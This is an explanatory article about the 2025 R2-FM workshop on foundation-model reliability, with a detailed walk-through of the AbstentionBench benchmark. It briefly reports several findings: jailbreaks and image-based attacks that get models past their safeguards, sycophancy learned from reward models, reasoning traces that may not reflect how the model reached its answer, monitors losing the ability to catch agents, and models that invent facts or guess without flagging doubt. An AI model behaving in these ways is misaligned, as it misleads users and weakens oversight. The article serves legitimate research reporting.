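# The Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (R2-FM) at ICML 2025

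## The event: date, place, people and how papers were chosen

The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (R2-FM) was a one-day research meeting in Vancouver on Saturday 19 July 2025, the last day of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covered how large AI models go wrong or do harm, and what researchers can do about it. The first edition took place in Vienna in May 2024, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

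A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) also count models that handle images together with text, and models that generate or edit images and video. People now use foundation models in law, medicine, education and finance, so a fault in one widely used model can cause problems in many places at once.

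Much of the research at the workshop concerns post-training, which follows a model's initial broad training and shapes how it answers, refuses or reasons. Some of it concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. AbstentionBench, one of the workshop's accepted papers, is an example.

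ICML is among the most prestigious conferences in machine learning. According to ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, the 2025 meeting was the 42nd and ran from 13 to 19 July at the Vancouver Convention Centre. The programme had five invited speakers, twelve tutorials, talks and posters on accepted papers, and the workshops (AIhub, *What's on the programme at #ICML2025*, 2025). Papers in the main conference go through its central review and appear in its proceedings. In its guidance for workshop proposals, ICML asks for topics that lean further towards new ideas, open problems and work between disciplines than the main conference does, and asks organisers to keep a good part of the day for posters and open discussion. Researchers can bring unfinished work to a workshop and get comments while they can still change it.

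Groups of researchers propose ICML workshops, and the conference selects among the proposals based on how well the theme fits ICML and how promising and original the topic is. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report about 150 proposals for 2025. ICML's 2025 workshop list has 33 entries, so a little over one in five proposals succeeded. After ICML accepted R2-FM, the workshop's own organisers and reviewers chose its papers.

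### Date, room and timetable

ICML scheduled the workshop for 19 July, from 8:50 to 17:05 Vancouver time, in West Ballroom C. Fifteen other workshops ran that day, several of them on related subjects, including models that memorise their training data, the technical side of AI governance, and the effect of training data on whether generative models can be trusted. A paper on privacy, for example, could reasonably have gone to any of three or four workshops, so the R2-FM papers are only part of the field's work on these questions that summer.

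The ICML 2025 workshop's own site is a less certain source. It still gives the date as "July 18 or 19", describes the format as hybrid, and has a timetable that the organisers marked as tentative. ICML's pages for the individual sessions differ from the workshop's site.

| | Workshop site's tentative plan | ICML's session pages |
|---|---|---|
| Opening remarks | 8:50–9:00 | 8:50–9:00 |
| Invited talks | Eight, of 30 minutes each | Numbered at least up to five |
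| Talks on submitted papers | Three, of 15 minutes each, at 10:00, 14:30 and 16:15 | Three; the first at 9:40–10:00, the second at 10:40–11:00, the third without a time |
| First poster session | 10:15–11:15 | 12:00–13:00, with lunch |
| Second poster session | 14:45–15:45 | 16:00–17:00, with coffee |
| Panel discussion | 17:00–18:00 | Unconfirmed |
| Closing remarks | None | Yes, without a time |
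| End of the day | 18:00 | 17:05 |

Where the two schedules differ, ICML's deserves more trust. It gives specific times for a specific date, and those times are consistent. *Poster Session 2 and Coffee Break* ends at 17:00, which leaves five minutes for the *Closing Remarks* before the workshop's stated end. ICML's schedule also moves the first posters from mid-morning to noon, in *Poster Session 1 and Lunch Break*. The workshop site had planned a one-hour panel for 17:00, which could not have fitted into a day that ended at 17:05. The organisers may have moved the panel to the afternoon or dropped it.

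The organisers seem to have based the plan for eight invited talks on the timetable of the 2024 Vienna workshop, which was almost identical, with the same start, break and eight invited-talk slots. They removed the names and added a panel at the end. They announced only five speakers, which is consistent with the listing of an *Invited Talk 5* on ICML's site. The morning schedule also fits five talks, since it leaves forty minutes free before each of the first two paper talks, enough for one invited talk each time and longer than the planned half hour. Most likely, five longer talks replaced the eight short ones, but this is an inference from the gaps in the schedule.

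The list of speakers is less certain. ICML's *Introduction and opening remarks* (2025) lists Xinyu Yang, one of the organisers, as the person who opened the day. The pages for *Invited Talk 3* and *Invited Talk 5* give no speaker's name or title, and neither do those for *Oral Talk 1*, *Oral Talk 2* and *Oral Talk 3*. Workshops usually give talk slots to the submissions their reviewers liked best, but without the titles we can't tell which three papers the organisers chose.

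### Organisers and speakers

The workshop's site names twelve organisers. Five were at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill: Mohit Bansal, Zhun Deng, Siwei Han, Peng Xia and Huaxiu Yao. Three were at Carnegie Mellon University: Giulia Fanti, Steven Wu and Xinyu Yang. The other four were Kate Donahue of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Han Shao of the University of Maryland, Hongyi Wang of Rutgers University, and David Madras of Google DeepMind.

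ICML's page lists nine of these people. It omits Siwei Han, Peng Xia and Zhun Deng, and prints Xinyu Yang's name twice. The repetition is probably a clerical error, since the page also repeats a name for the workshop on efficient systems for foundation models. Neither site explains the three omissions. Deng helped organise the first edition, so his absence from ICML's list does not prove that he had no part in the second. Bansal also co-organised a workshop at the same conference on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular data or knowledge from a model after training.

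On the workshop's site, the organisers announced five invited speakers, all at universities. Their earlier publications give some idea of why they were invited, but not of what they said in Vancouver.

- Manish Raghavan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2016 that three plausible definitions of a fair risk score cannot all hold at once, except in special cases.
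- Richard Zemel, of Columbia University, is a co-author of *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), which defines fairness as treating similar individuals similarly and turns that idea into a mathematical constraint.
- Sarah H. Cen, of Carnegie Mellon, worked out with Devavrat Shah in 2021 how a regulator could audit the algorithm that filters a social media feed without seeing its inner workings.
- Andrew Ilyas, also of Carnegie Mellon, was the first author of a 2019 paper on adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail. He and his colleagues traced them to patterns in the data that do help prediction but that people do not perceive.
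- René Vidal, of the University of Pennsylvania, is a co-author of the survey by Yang and colleagues, which shares its title with the workshop.

The papers by Raghavan, Zemel and Cen all deal with fairness or oversight and predate the current generation of chatbots. Judging by these papers, the invited programme leaned towards the "responsible" half of the workshop's name and towards people who had studied automated decisions about individuals before turning to foundation models.

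### From submission to acceptance

The organisers opened submissions on 29 April 2025 through OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use to manage reviewing. Authors could submit until 30 May had ended in every time zone. Decisions were due on 26 June, which left the organisers 27 days to assign the papers, collect reviews and choose which to accept. Final versions were due on 4 July, fifteen days before the meeting. The organisers said they would not extend any deadline under any circumstances.

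The workshop took submissions in two tracks. Technical papers could be up to nine pages, about the length of a full conference paper. Vision or position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction and need not report new results, could be up to four. References and appendices did not count towards the limit, but the main text had to make sense without them because reviewers did not have to read them.

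Reviewing was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Authors had to keep their names out of the paper, any supplementary material and any linked code. They also had to leave out acknowledgements and cite their own earlier work without revealing that it was theirs. The organisers said they would reject papers that broke these rules.

The organisers recruited at least some of the reviewers through an open call on the workshop's site. Applicants had to be familiar with the subject. Reviewing experience was welcome but not required.

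R2-FM was a non-archival workshop, meaning it published no proceedings, so authors could submit the same work to a conference or journal afterwards or at the same time. Papers already under review or recently accepted at another venue were also eligible, if that venue's rules allowed it. The organisers kept submissions and reviews private and promised to make only the accepted papers public.

Acceptance means that a paper passed a review in which its authors' names and reputations were not supposed to count, and that the organisers thought it worth discussing with specialists. This is useful but limited information, because a reviewer could recommend a paper without opening the appendix, where authors in this field often put their proofs, prompts and experimental details. The rules did not require anyone to run the code. Outsiders also cannot see what the reviewers objected to or how close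 a paper came to rejection, although they can at conferences that publish their reviews.

The same rules also allowed some papers that a conference had already accepted, which is a stronger record than workshop acceptance alone. "Accepted at R2-FM" therefore covers both early drafts and finished work, and a reader has to check each paper's later history to tell which it is.

The workshop's acceptance rate is unknown. Neither its site nor ICML's pages give the number of submissions or acceptances, list the papers or mention any awards. Organisers often publish such figures when they advertise the next edition. In ICML's 2026 workshop list, for example, the organisers of a workshop on AI for the life sciences, held on the same Saturday as R2-FM, reported around 200 submissions over their first two editions. That figure gives a rough sense of scale for a workshop at this level, but it isn't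 a safe basis for estimating R2-FM's size.

### The 2024 edition and the search for a third

The first R2-FM was held at ICLR 2024 on 11 May 2024, also in hybrid form. Its site lists nine organisers. Three of them, Yao, Bansal and Deng, also organised the Vancouver workshop, but most of that team was new. Deng had moved from Columbia to Chapel Hill in the meantime. The six who left were Chelsea Finn and Eric Mitchell of Stanford University, He He of New York University, Pavel Izmailov of OpenAI and New York University, Pang Wei Koh of the University of Washington, and Cihang Xie of the University of California, Santa Cruz.

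Some of the earlier group stayed connected through the survey by Yang and colleagues. Its long author list includes five of the 2025 organisers (Yang, Xia, Deng, Bansal and Yao), three of the six who had left (Izmailov, Koh and Xie), and two of the 2024 speakers.

None of the speakers listed for the 2024 workshop in Vienna was on the 2025 list for Vancouver. The 2024 timetable has Lilian Weng, Been Kim, Denny Zhou, Mor Geva, Andrew Wilson, Weijie Su, James Zou and Nicolas Papernot. That timetable was also tentative, and the site's separate list of invited speakers omits Weng. ICLR's page for the workshop gives session times but no names, so it is unclear whether she spoke. Kim and Zhou were at Google DeepMind, whereas the 2025 list had nobody from a company.

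Titles of the talks on submitted papers are available for at least the Vienna edition. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* described attacks on the hidden statistical signals that mark a text as machine-written. *Value Augmented Sampling* presented a way to steer a language model's output by predicting the reward each continuation would earn. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* examined whether a model's answers to opinion polls mean what researchers had taken them to mean. There was also a talk from "AISI", most probably the British government's AI Safety Institute.

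The rules changed between the 2024 workshop in Vienna and the 2025 one in Vancouver, mostly to allow longer and more finished work. In 2024 every submission had to fit into four pages, including figures and tables, with a fifth page allowed in the final version. The 2025 organisers raised the limit to nine pages for technical papers and kept four for vision and position papers. They also dropped a 2024 condition that papers recently accepted at another venue were eligible only if they had not appeared in published proceedings. The 2024 call had no rule on anonymity. The 2024 organisers moved their submission deadline from 3 to 10 February, which may be why the 2025 organisers were so firm about extensions. Both editions were non-archival and kept their reviews private.

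R2-FM is separate from ResponsibleFM, the NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, which took place in Mexico City.

No third edition of R2-FM is among the 44 workshops that ICML accepted for 2026 or the 102 that NeurIPS (2026) announced for December of that year. It is unclear from these lists whether the series returned to ICLR, where it started, or whether anyone proposed a third edition. If the organisers did apply to ICML, their chances were poor, since Neu and Paquette received 247 proposals for the 44 places and had to decide case by case whether to readmit an established workshop or give a new group a turn on the same topic. Two other workshops held that Saturday in Vancouver, on memorisation and on technical AI governance, returned for a second edition.

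## What the organisers meant by reliable and responsible

The organisers never defined "reliable" or "responsible", so their research questions are the best guide to what they meant. ICML's page lists seven, labelled diagnosis, evaluation, sources, generalization, governance, guarantee and practice. The workshop's own site gathers much the same material into four groups. The survey by Yang and colleagues, published later in 2025, covers the same programme at far greater length and includes definitions.

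### The research questions

The site's first group, "Diagnosis and Evaluation", is about finding out what goes wrong. ICML's text gives three examples under diagnosis: prompt sensitivity, lack of self-consistency and hallucination. A prompt-sensitive model changes its answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on whether the prompt contained phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I think". Phrases expressing great certainty made the answers worse. A model lacks self-consistency if it gives conflicting answers to the same question on different tries, and it hallucinates when it states something false as fact. Evaluation covers the dangerous things a model can do, such as writing a convincing phishing email for a criminal, and its effect on society. The site also lists the problem of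 building benchmarks when few human-labelled answers exist.

"Sources and Mitigation" covers the causes of faults and their remedies. When a translation system turns "the engineer solved the problem" into German, it may default to the masculine "der Ingenieur". In one English–German collection of texts, that form was 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin", so the training data is the likely source. The training objective can also be at fault. During post-training, developers often use a second model to score answers, and if it gives high scores to anything agreeable, the main model learns to agree with users who are wrong. ICML's version of the question covers understanding the causes but not mitigation, which only the site mentions.

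The third group, "Governance and Guarantee", combines rules, monitoring and proof. Real-time monitoring matters most for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own and could do damage before anyone notices. Monitoring has become harder since the workshop. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

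A guarantee is meant to prevent a different failure, in which a safety filter stops every attack its developers tried but lets a new one through. One defence in the survey makes several copies of a prompt, alters each at random, and compares the model's responses to spot an attack. Such defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but they often need more computation and make the model less useful.

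"Adaptation and Applications" covers ICML's questions on generalization and practice. The questions on generalization are about whether safeguards still work once a model gains new abilities. For example, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in text may comply when the request comes with a specially altered picture. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which a single picture made a model follow a wide range of harmful instructions. The questions on practice are about using expert knowledge in fields such as drug discovery, education and medicine. The survey's examples of discrimination include a health assessment tool that gives insurers higher risk scores for patients from certain ethnic backgrounds. A health care specialist would know to look for this, but a general benchmark might not test for it.

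### What changed after 2024

All six questions from the 2024 call reappear in ICML's 2025 list with small changes. The 2025 list adds one on generalization, which mentions "long CoT" (chain of thought, the written steps that reasoning models produce). Between the two editions, OpenAI released o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, both reasoning models that do better by computing for longer when they answer. Researchers call this test-time scaling, and the organisers added it to their list of topics for papers.

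Long chains of thought create their own reliability problem. They can run to thousands or even hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Yang and colleagues warn that the written steps may be a justification made up afterwards rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. Someone who checks the steps could therefore approve reasoning the model never used.

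The organisers also added real-time monitoring and embodied models, which act in the physical world, for instance by controlling a robot. They changed "fine-tuning" to "post-training" in the topic list. They dropped a question about predicting the consequences of misuse and an example about spurious features, which are accidental patterns that a model mistakes for meaningful ones. In 2024 they described stakeholders as ranging "from developers to end-users", but in 2025 they named developers, practitioners and policymakers and left out end users.

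The introduction changed more between 2024 and 2025 than the research agenda did. In 2024 the organisers wrote that models had become pivotal in many applications. On the 2025 site they wrote about models advancing towards artificial general intelligence "or even superintelligence", and about a future of "human-AI symbiosis". But both calls list "aligning models with potentially superhuman capabilities to human values" as a topic. Embodied models appear in the 2025 introduction but have no topic of their own. The site also lists sustainability among its concerns, but none of the questions or topics mention it. The main new subject for papers is reasoning models.

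### How the survey defines the two words

Several organisers and speakers from both editions wrote the survey, and Xinyu Yang led the project. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR, 2025) gave the paper a Survey Certification, its label for surveys it considers especially thorough or insightful, that October. The authors do not present the survey as a product of the workshop, and neither the introduction nor the conclusion mentions the workshop. The survey covers research available up to May 2025, the month workshop submissions closed, so it is not a summary of the workshop's papers. Its definitions are therefore good evidence of how people around the workshop used the words, but they are not the workshop's official definitions.

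Yang and colleagues define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions "accurately, consistently, and robustly", especially under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. For example, a model trained before 2023 may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain after his move to Inter Miami. They define responsibility as the alignment of a model's behaviour with ethical principles and societal values, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

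Neither definition is quite complete. The first omits uncertainty, although the survey has a long chapter on it. A research group's page about the survey includes it by describing reliable models as "robust, calibrated, safe", but this lists safety under reliability, while the paper puts security under responsibility. The second definition treats responsibility as a property of the model, whereas the workshop's organisers wrote about the responsible design, deployment and governance of models, which are things people do. In a practical reading that combines these, a reliable model behaves correctly and consistently and signals when its output is uncertain, and people build and use a responsible model in ways that respect safety, privacy, fairness and transparency.

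The authors divide the field into nine areas: bias and fairness, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. They examine these areas in four kinds of model, from language models to video generators. Hallucination, uncertainty and distribution shift clearly belong to reliability, while fairness, security and privacy belong to responsibility. Alignment could go under either. Detection is an odd fit, because a detector is a separate tool and provides little evidence of how well the original model behaves.

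The survey also covers some deliberate misuse, although Yang and colleagues say in the introduction that they focus on models "used as intended by their developers" and leave misuse to others. Its security chapter covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and its closing chapter discusses election misinformation and voice-cloning fraud. The workshop's question about harmful capabilities was not limited to intended use.

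### Expected calibration error

Calibration is one part of reliability that researchers can measure with simple arithmetic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer internally, or a figure it states when asked.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

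$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n* is the total number of answers and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. The term acc(*b*) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and we use three bins:

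| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 × 0 = 0 |
| 50–80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The ECE is 0 + 0.030 + 0.075 = 0.105, so the model's confidence is off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the model is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time. Modern neural networks are usually overconfident in this way. Yang and colleagues describe ECE in words as a plain average over the bins, which would give 8.3 points here. The standard version weights each bin by its number of answers, because in a plain average a bin with three answers would count as much as one with 300.

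A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. The model in the example got 66 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer 66% confidence, its ECE would be 0, but that figure couldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check. ECE also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong, so it suits multiple-choice questions much better than summaries or stories.

Post-training can also worsen calibration. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. Yang and colleagues report evidence that this can make the model's internal probabilities less well calibrated. In one study, the confidence figures that models trained this way stated in writing were more reliable than their internal probabilities.

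### Where the survey sees gaps

The limits of ECE are part of a wider problem with research on uncertainty. Yang and colleagues note that most experiments use trivia questions with one short answer, while people mostly use language models for long answers to open-ended requests. This is a serious gap for the whole programme, since a warning that works only on trivia is of little use to a doctor or lawyer who asks for a long document. Some methods estimate uncertainty by generating several answers and checking whether they agree, which can multiply the computation for a query by two to 20 or more. It is unclear whether any advanced method reliably beats a simple score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

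Research on hallucination has a similar weakness. Researchers often check a model's claim against text from an outside source, but the source may be wrong, and the model that makes the comparison can also hallucinate. Most of this research concerns text, so less is known about false content in generated images, video and audio.

The authors find no consistent definition of fairness. One definition they use requires a model to get the same average score on prompts about two groups, whatever quality the score measures. They accept that other definitions are also reasonable and that fairness can conflict with accuracy when a model describes an unequal society. Most tests score single words or paragraphs and can miss a bias that builds up over a long answer.

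The longest-term gap is supervising systems more capable than people. Human feedback helps only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they may not be able to do for a much more capable system.

### Does the pairing help?

The workshop's title excluded little. The organisers invited papers on "new dimensions" of reliability and responsibility, and on theoretical foundations, including continual learning and reinforcement learning, neither of which has to concern safety or trust. The subject also overlapped with several other ICML workshops that Saturday, including one on using interpretability research to improve models. The title did exclude work whose only aim was to make models faster or cheaper, which had its own workshop that day.

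The survey treats the subjects together because specialised reviews can miss the links and trade-offs between them. It compares 15 earlier surveys and finds that only two gave much space to such links, though it says its classification may be imperfect. Its last chapter describes six overlaps, most of them within reliability or within responsibility rather than between the two. For example, security and privacy, which both belong to responsibility, overlap because a model may appear to have deleted someone's personal data, as European law can require, while an attacker may still recover it by asking repeatedly. Hallucination, uncertainty and distribution shift all belong to reliability.

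Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, links reliability and responsibility more clearly. It makes the model more robust, but it can reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Yang and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than their argument. They cite hate-speech detectors that wrongly flagged harmless African American English, which shows a bias against a dialect but not that adversarial training caused it.

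Calibration is a stronger reason to pair reliability with responsibility. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. It got 90% right on the 50 questions from native English speakers and 70% right on the 50 from non-native speakers. The model is underconfident with the first group and overconfident with the second, but the overall score shows neither error. Yang and colleagues describe multicalibration, which checks calibration within groups as well as overall to look for such errors.

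Even calibration within each group does not settle what is fair. It is one of three conditions in Raghavan's 2016 proof with Kleinberg and Mullainathan. The second is that people who turn out to have the predicted outcome, such as an illness, should get the same average risk score in both groups. The third is that the same should hold for people who do not. If the illness is more common in one group and the predictions are imperfect, no model can meet all three conditions. A developer who improves calibration in each group may therefore have to accept different average scores for people in different groups who have the same outcome, and would not discover this by measuring reliability alone.

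## Accepted papers that measure how models fail

*AbstentionBench* is a benchmark that tests whether language models withhold an answer when a question has no definite one. If a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight, a reliable model should ask for the weight instead of naming a dose. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions with gaps or flaws of this sort, and even the best model answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones. All four authors were at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. ICML lists their poster under the R2-FM workshop.

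Researchers call this kind of holding back "abstention". The benchmark defines it broadly to include saying "I don't know", asking for a missing detail, adding a clear caveat or correcting a mistake in the question. Refusing a request because it is dangerous doesn't count, since a model can refuse to help with a crime without being uncertain about anything. The authors therefore left out one dataset's safety questions.

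### Six kinds of unanswerable question

| Kind | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What is the audience score for the newest season of a television series? |
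| Subjective | The answer depends on the person's point of view | Who is the most innovative inventor today? |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a necessary detail | A counselor advises Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

Some of the wrong answers are elaborate. OLMo 7B, a small open model, replied that Orwell began *Tom Sawyer* in 1938 and finished it in 1939. For the question about Betty and James, it invented a sentence in which Betty wants to major in computer science and cited it as part of the text.

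### Building the benchmark

The researchers first searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty in language models and found 183. Links in those papers led them to a shortlist of 82 datasets. They read through each dataset and kept those that were public and suitably licensed and that included at least some questions a model should not answer directly. This left 16 general datasets, on subjects from medicine to moral dilemmas, and one of unsolvable maths word problems.

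They made the other three themselves from well-known tests: GSM8K (school maths), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) and the maths parts of MMLU. They picked problems that give information before the final question, copied each one, and deleted that information from the copy. Each problem therefore has a solvable and an unsolvable version, so the same test can measure both accuracy and abstention. They did the same with MediQ, a medical dataset, by removing everything about the patient.

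This method takes little effort, but it can produce questions nobody would ask. One of the science items became "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", with four pairs of places in a cell as the answer options. A person who saw this in an exam would probably guess. The multiple-choice format encourages a model to guess too, so a failure here is weaker evidence about everyday use than a failure on the question about the dog's medicine.

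The stale questions have a different problem, which is that a model can't tell which answers changed after its training ended. For FreshQA, a dataset of questions about current affairs, the benchmark labels a question unanswerable if its answer changed between the editions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, which were chosen to fall on either side of the models' training. If a model adds the same sensible warning to its answers to two questions about current events, the benchmark may count one warning as correct and the other as excessive caution.

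The full benchmark has about 35,000 questions, with at most 3,500 from any one dataset. It includes answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never answering.

### Precision and recall

The main score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate:

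$$\mathrm{recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}} \qquad \mathrm{precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

A third score, F1, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose two models each get ten questions, five of them unanswerable. The first abstains on three unanswerable questions and one answerable question. The second abstains on all ten.

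| | Correct abstentions | Mistaken abstentions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% | 67% |
| Always abstains | 5 | 5 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% | 67% |

The second model is useless, but only its precision shows this. It has full recall because recall doesn't measure what happens on answerable questions, and its F1 is as good as the first model's.

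Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because they found that precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. A later re-run with the version of *AbstentionBench* in Inspect Evals, a public library of tests from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, casts some doubt on this. The developers of that version ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on up to 100 questions per dataset. Recall was 65.7%, almost exactly the 66% in the original paper, but precision was only 54.2%, meaning that nearly half of the model's abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

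The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, which may explain some of the gap. The re-run pools 22 datasets, including one the paper excluded, into one overall score, whereas the original precision figures are for individual datasets. Still, anyone who uses the benchmark to choose a model should check precision as well as recall. The paper's comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones is less affected by this problem, because F1 fell along with recall.

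### A language model as judge

Twenty models answering 35,000 questions produce about 700,000 responses, too many for people to read, so another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains. It receives the question, the response and a description of what abstention looks like in that kind of case, and outputs "yes" or "no". With a second prompt, the same model checks answers to the answerable questions against reference answers.

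To test the judge, three authors independently labelled 300 responses and discussed every disagreement. They used half of the responses to improve the judge and the other half for the final check, in which the judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. With only about 150 responses in that half, the figure could easily be off by five percentage points either way.

Larger judges were no more accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 89% accurate and rarely labeled an answer as an abstention, but it missed 23% of the real abstentions. The small Llama judge missed 17%. The authors chose it because it was cheap and missed the fewest abstentions. Since it still misses some, even a model that abstained perfectly could score below 100% recall.

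Two details of the set-up matter more than the 88%. First, the judge's instructions include the benchmark's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge influenced by the label will tend to classify a vague response as an abstention when the model should abstain and as an answer when it shouldn't, which would raise both recall and precision. Second, the human check used responses from only two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the general datasets, and included no questions from the three maths and science sets built for the paper. The check therefore provides little direct evidence of the judge's accuracy on the responses used for the paper's best-known result.

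### Larger models abstain little better

The 20 models include GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and open models such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Thirteen of the 20 are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 or 3.3, or other developers' adaptations of them. This makes the selection less useful as a survey of the industry, but it allows close comparisons between models that differ in only one or two respects.

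Model size is one of these. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their average recall was 66%, 64% and 68%, respectively. The largest version is about 50 times the size of the smallest, but it correctly abstained on only two more unanswerable questions in every hundred, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 74%, compared with 70% for the smallest. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, had the best average recall of all 20 models at 71%, ahead of GPT-4o at 69%.

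These averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about unknowable things, but some almost never abstained on MediQ, where details about the patient were missing. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of the questions with unknown answers but on only 53% of those with false premises. A false premise is easy to miss when the rest of the question sounds normal, while a question about the 2050 Olympics obviously can't be answered yet.

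More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining. They abstained more on the altered GSM8K maths problems but less on FreshQA, where models that knew more about current events were worse at allowing for changes after their training.

The paper also examines how abstention changes during post-training, using Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the one they prefer. In the third, it receives a reward when a program can verify that its answer is correct. In the 70-billion-parameter version, average recall rose from 49% before post-training to 57% after the first stage and 67% after the second, then fell to 66% after the third. In the smaller version, the third stage lowered it from 53% to 51%.

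Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding checkable answers teaches a model to be definite even when it shouldn't be. This is plausible, but a fall of one or two points is weak support for it. The earlier gains also call for some caution, because Tülu's training data included questions from the same source as one of the benchmark's datasets. The first stage sharply lowered recall on questions with underspecified context, and this exception is more informative than the gains. Kirichenko and colleagues think the training data may have had too few examples of this kind, which developers could correct fairly easily.

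### What the 24% measures

The best-known result is that fine-tuning a model for reasoning lowers abstention "by 24% on average". The authors compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers made them. The average scores in the paper's appendix show that the figure is a difference in percentage points of recall:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning version | Recall before | Recall after | Fall in points | Fall relative to the start |
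|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% | 46% | 20 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 71% | 43% | 28 | 39% |
| Average | | 68.5% | 44.5% | 24 | 35% |

The reasoning versions abstained on 24 fewer of every 100 unanswerable questions, losing about a third of their correct abstentions. As intended, the training made both models more accurate on answerable questions, by three and five points. Recall also fell on the maths and science sets, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest.

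In one example of this failure, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the authors had removed the ladder's length and the speed of its base. The model wrote several times that the length was missing. It then tried 5 metres and 6 metres, worked backwards from the four options, and wrote that it was going in circles. It finally chose option B, with no caveat.

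Recall rose when the judge read the written reasoning as well as the final answer, because the reasoning often expressed doubt. But precision fell, since these models also express doubt while solving problems that have a good answer. A developer therefore could not simply treat any hesitation in the reasoning as an abstention.

More reasoning didn't improve recall. s1.1 was tested with reasoning limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, after which it had to answer. With more tokens it solved more of the solvable problems, but its recall stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on the maths word problems. DeepSeek's model showed a similar pattern on the science and MMLU sets. On the other two sets it usually stopped reasoning well before the limit, so raising the limit made little difference.

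The evidence about these two models is stronger than the evidence about reasoning models in general. Both learned by imitating reasoning generated by DeepSeek's larger R1 model, so they may have acquired the same behavior from it. OpenAI's o1, which had a different origin, averaged 66%, level with Llama 3.3 and slightly below GPT-4o. o1 has no non-reasoning counterpart to compare it with, but its score doesn't suggest a large drop. Changing its "reasoning effort" setting had no consistent effect. On the altered science questions, recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

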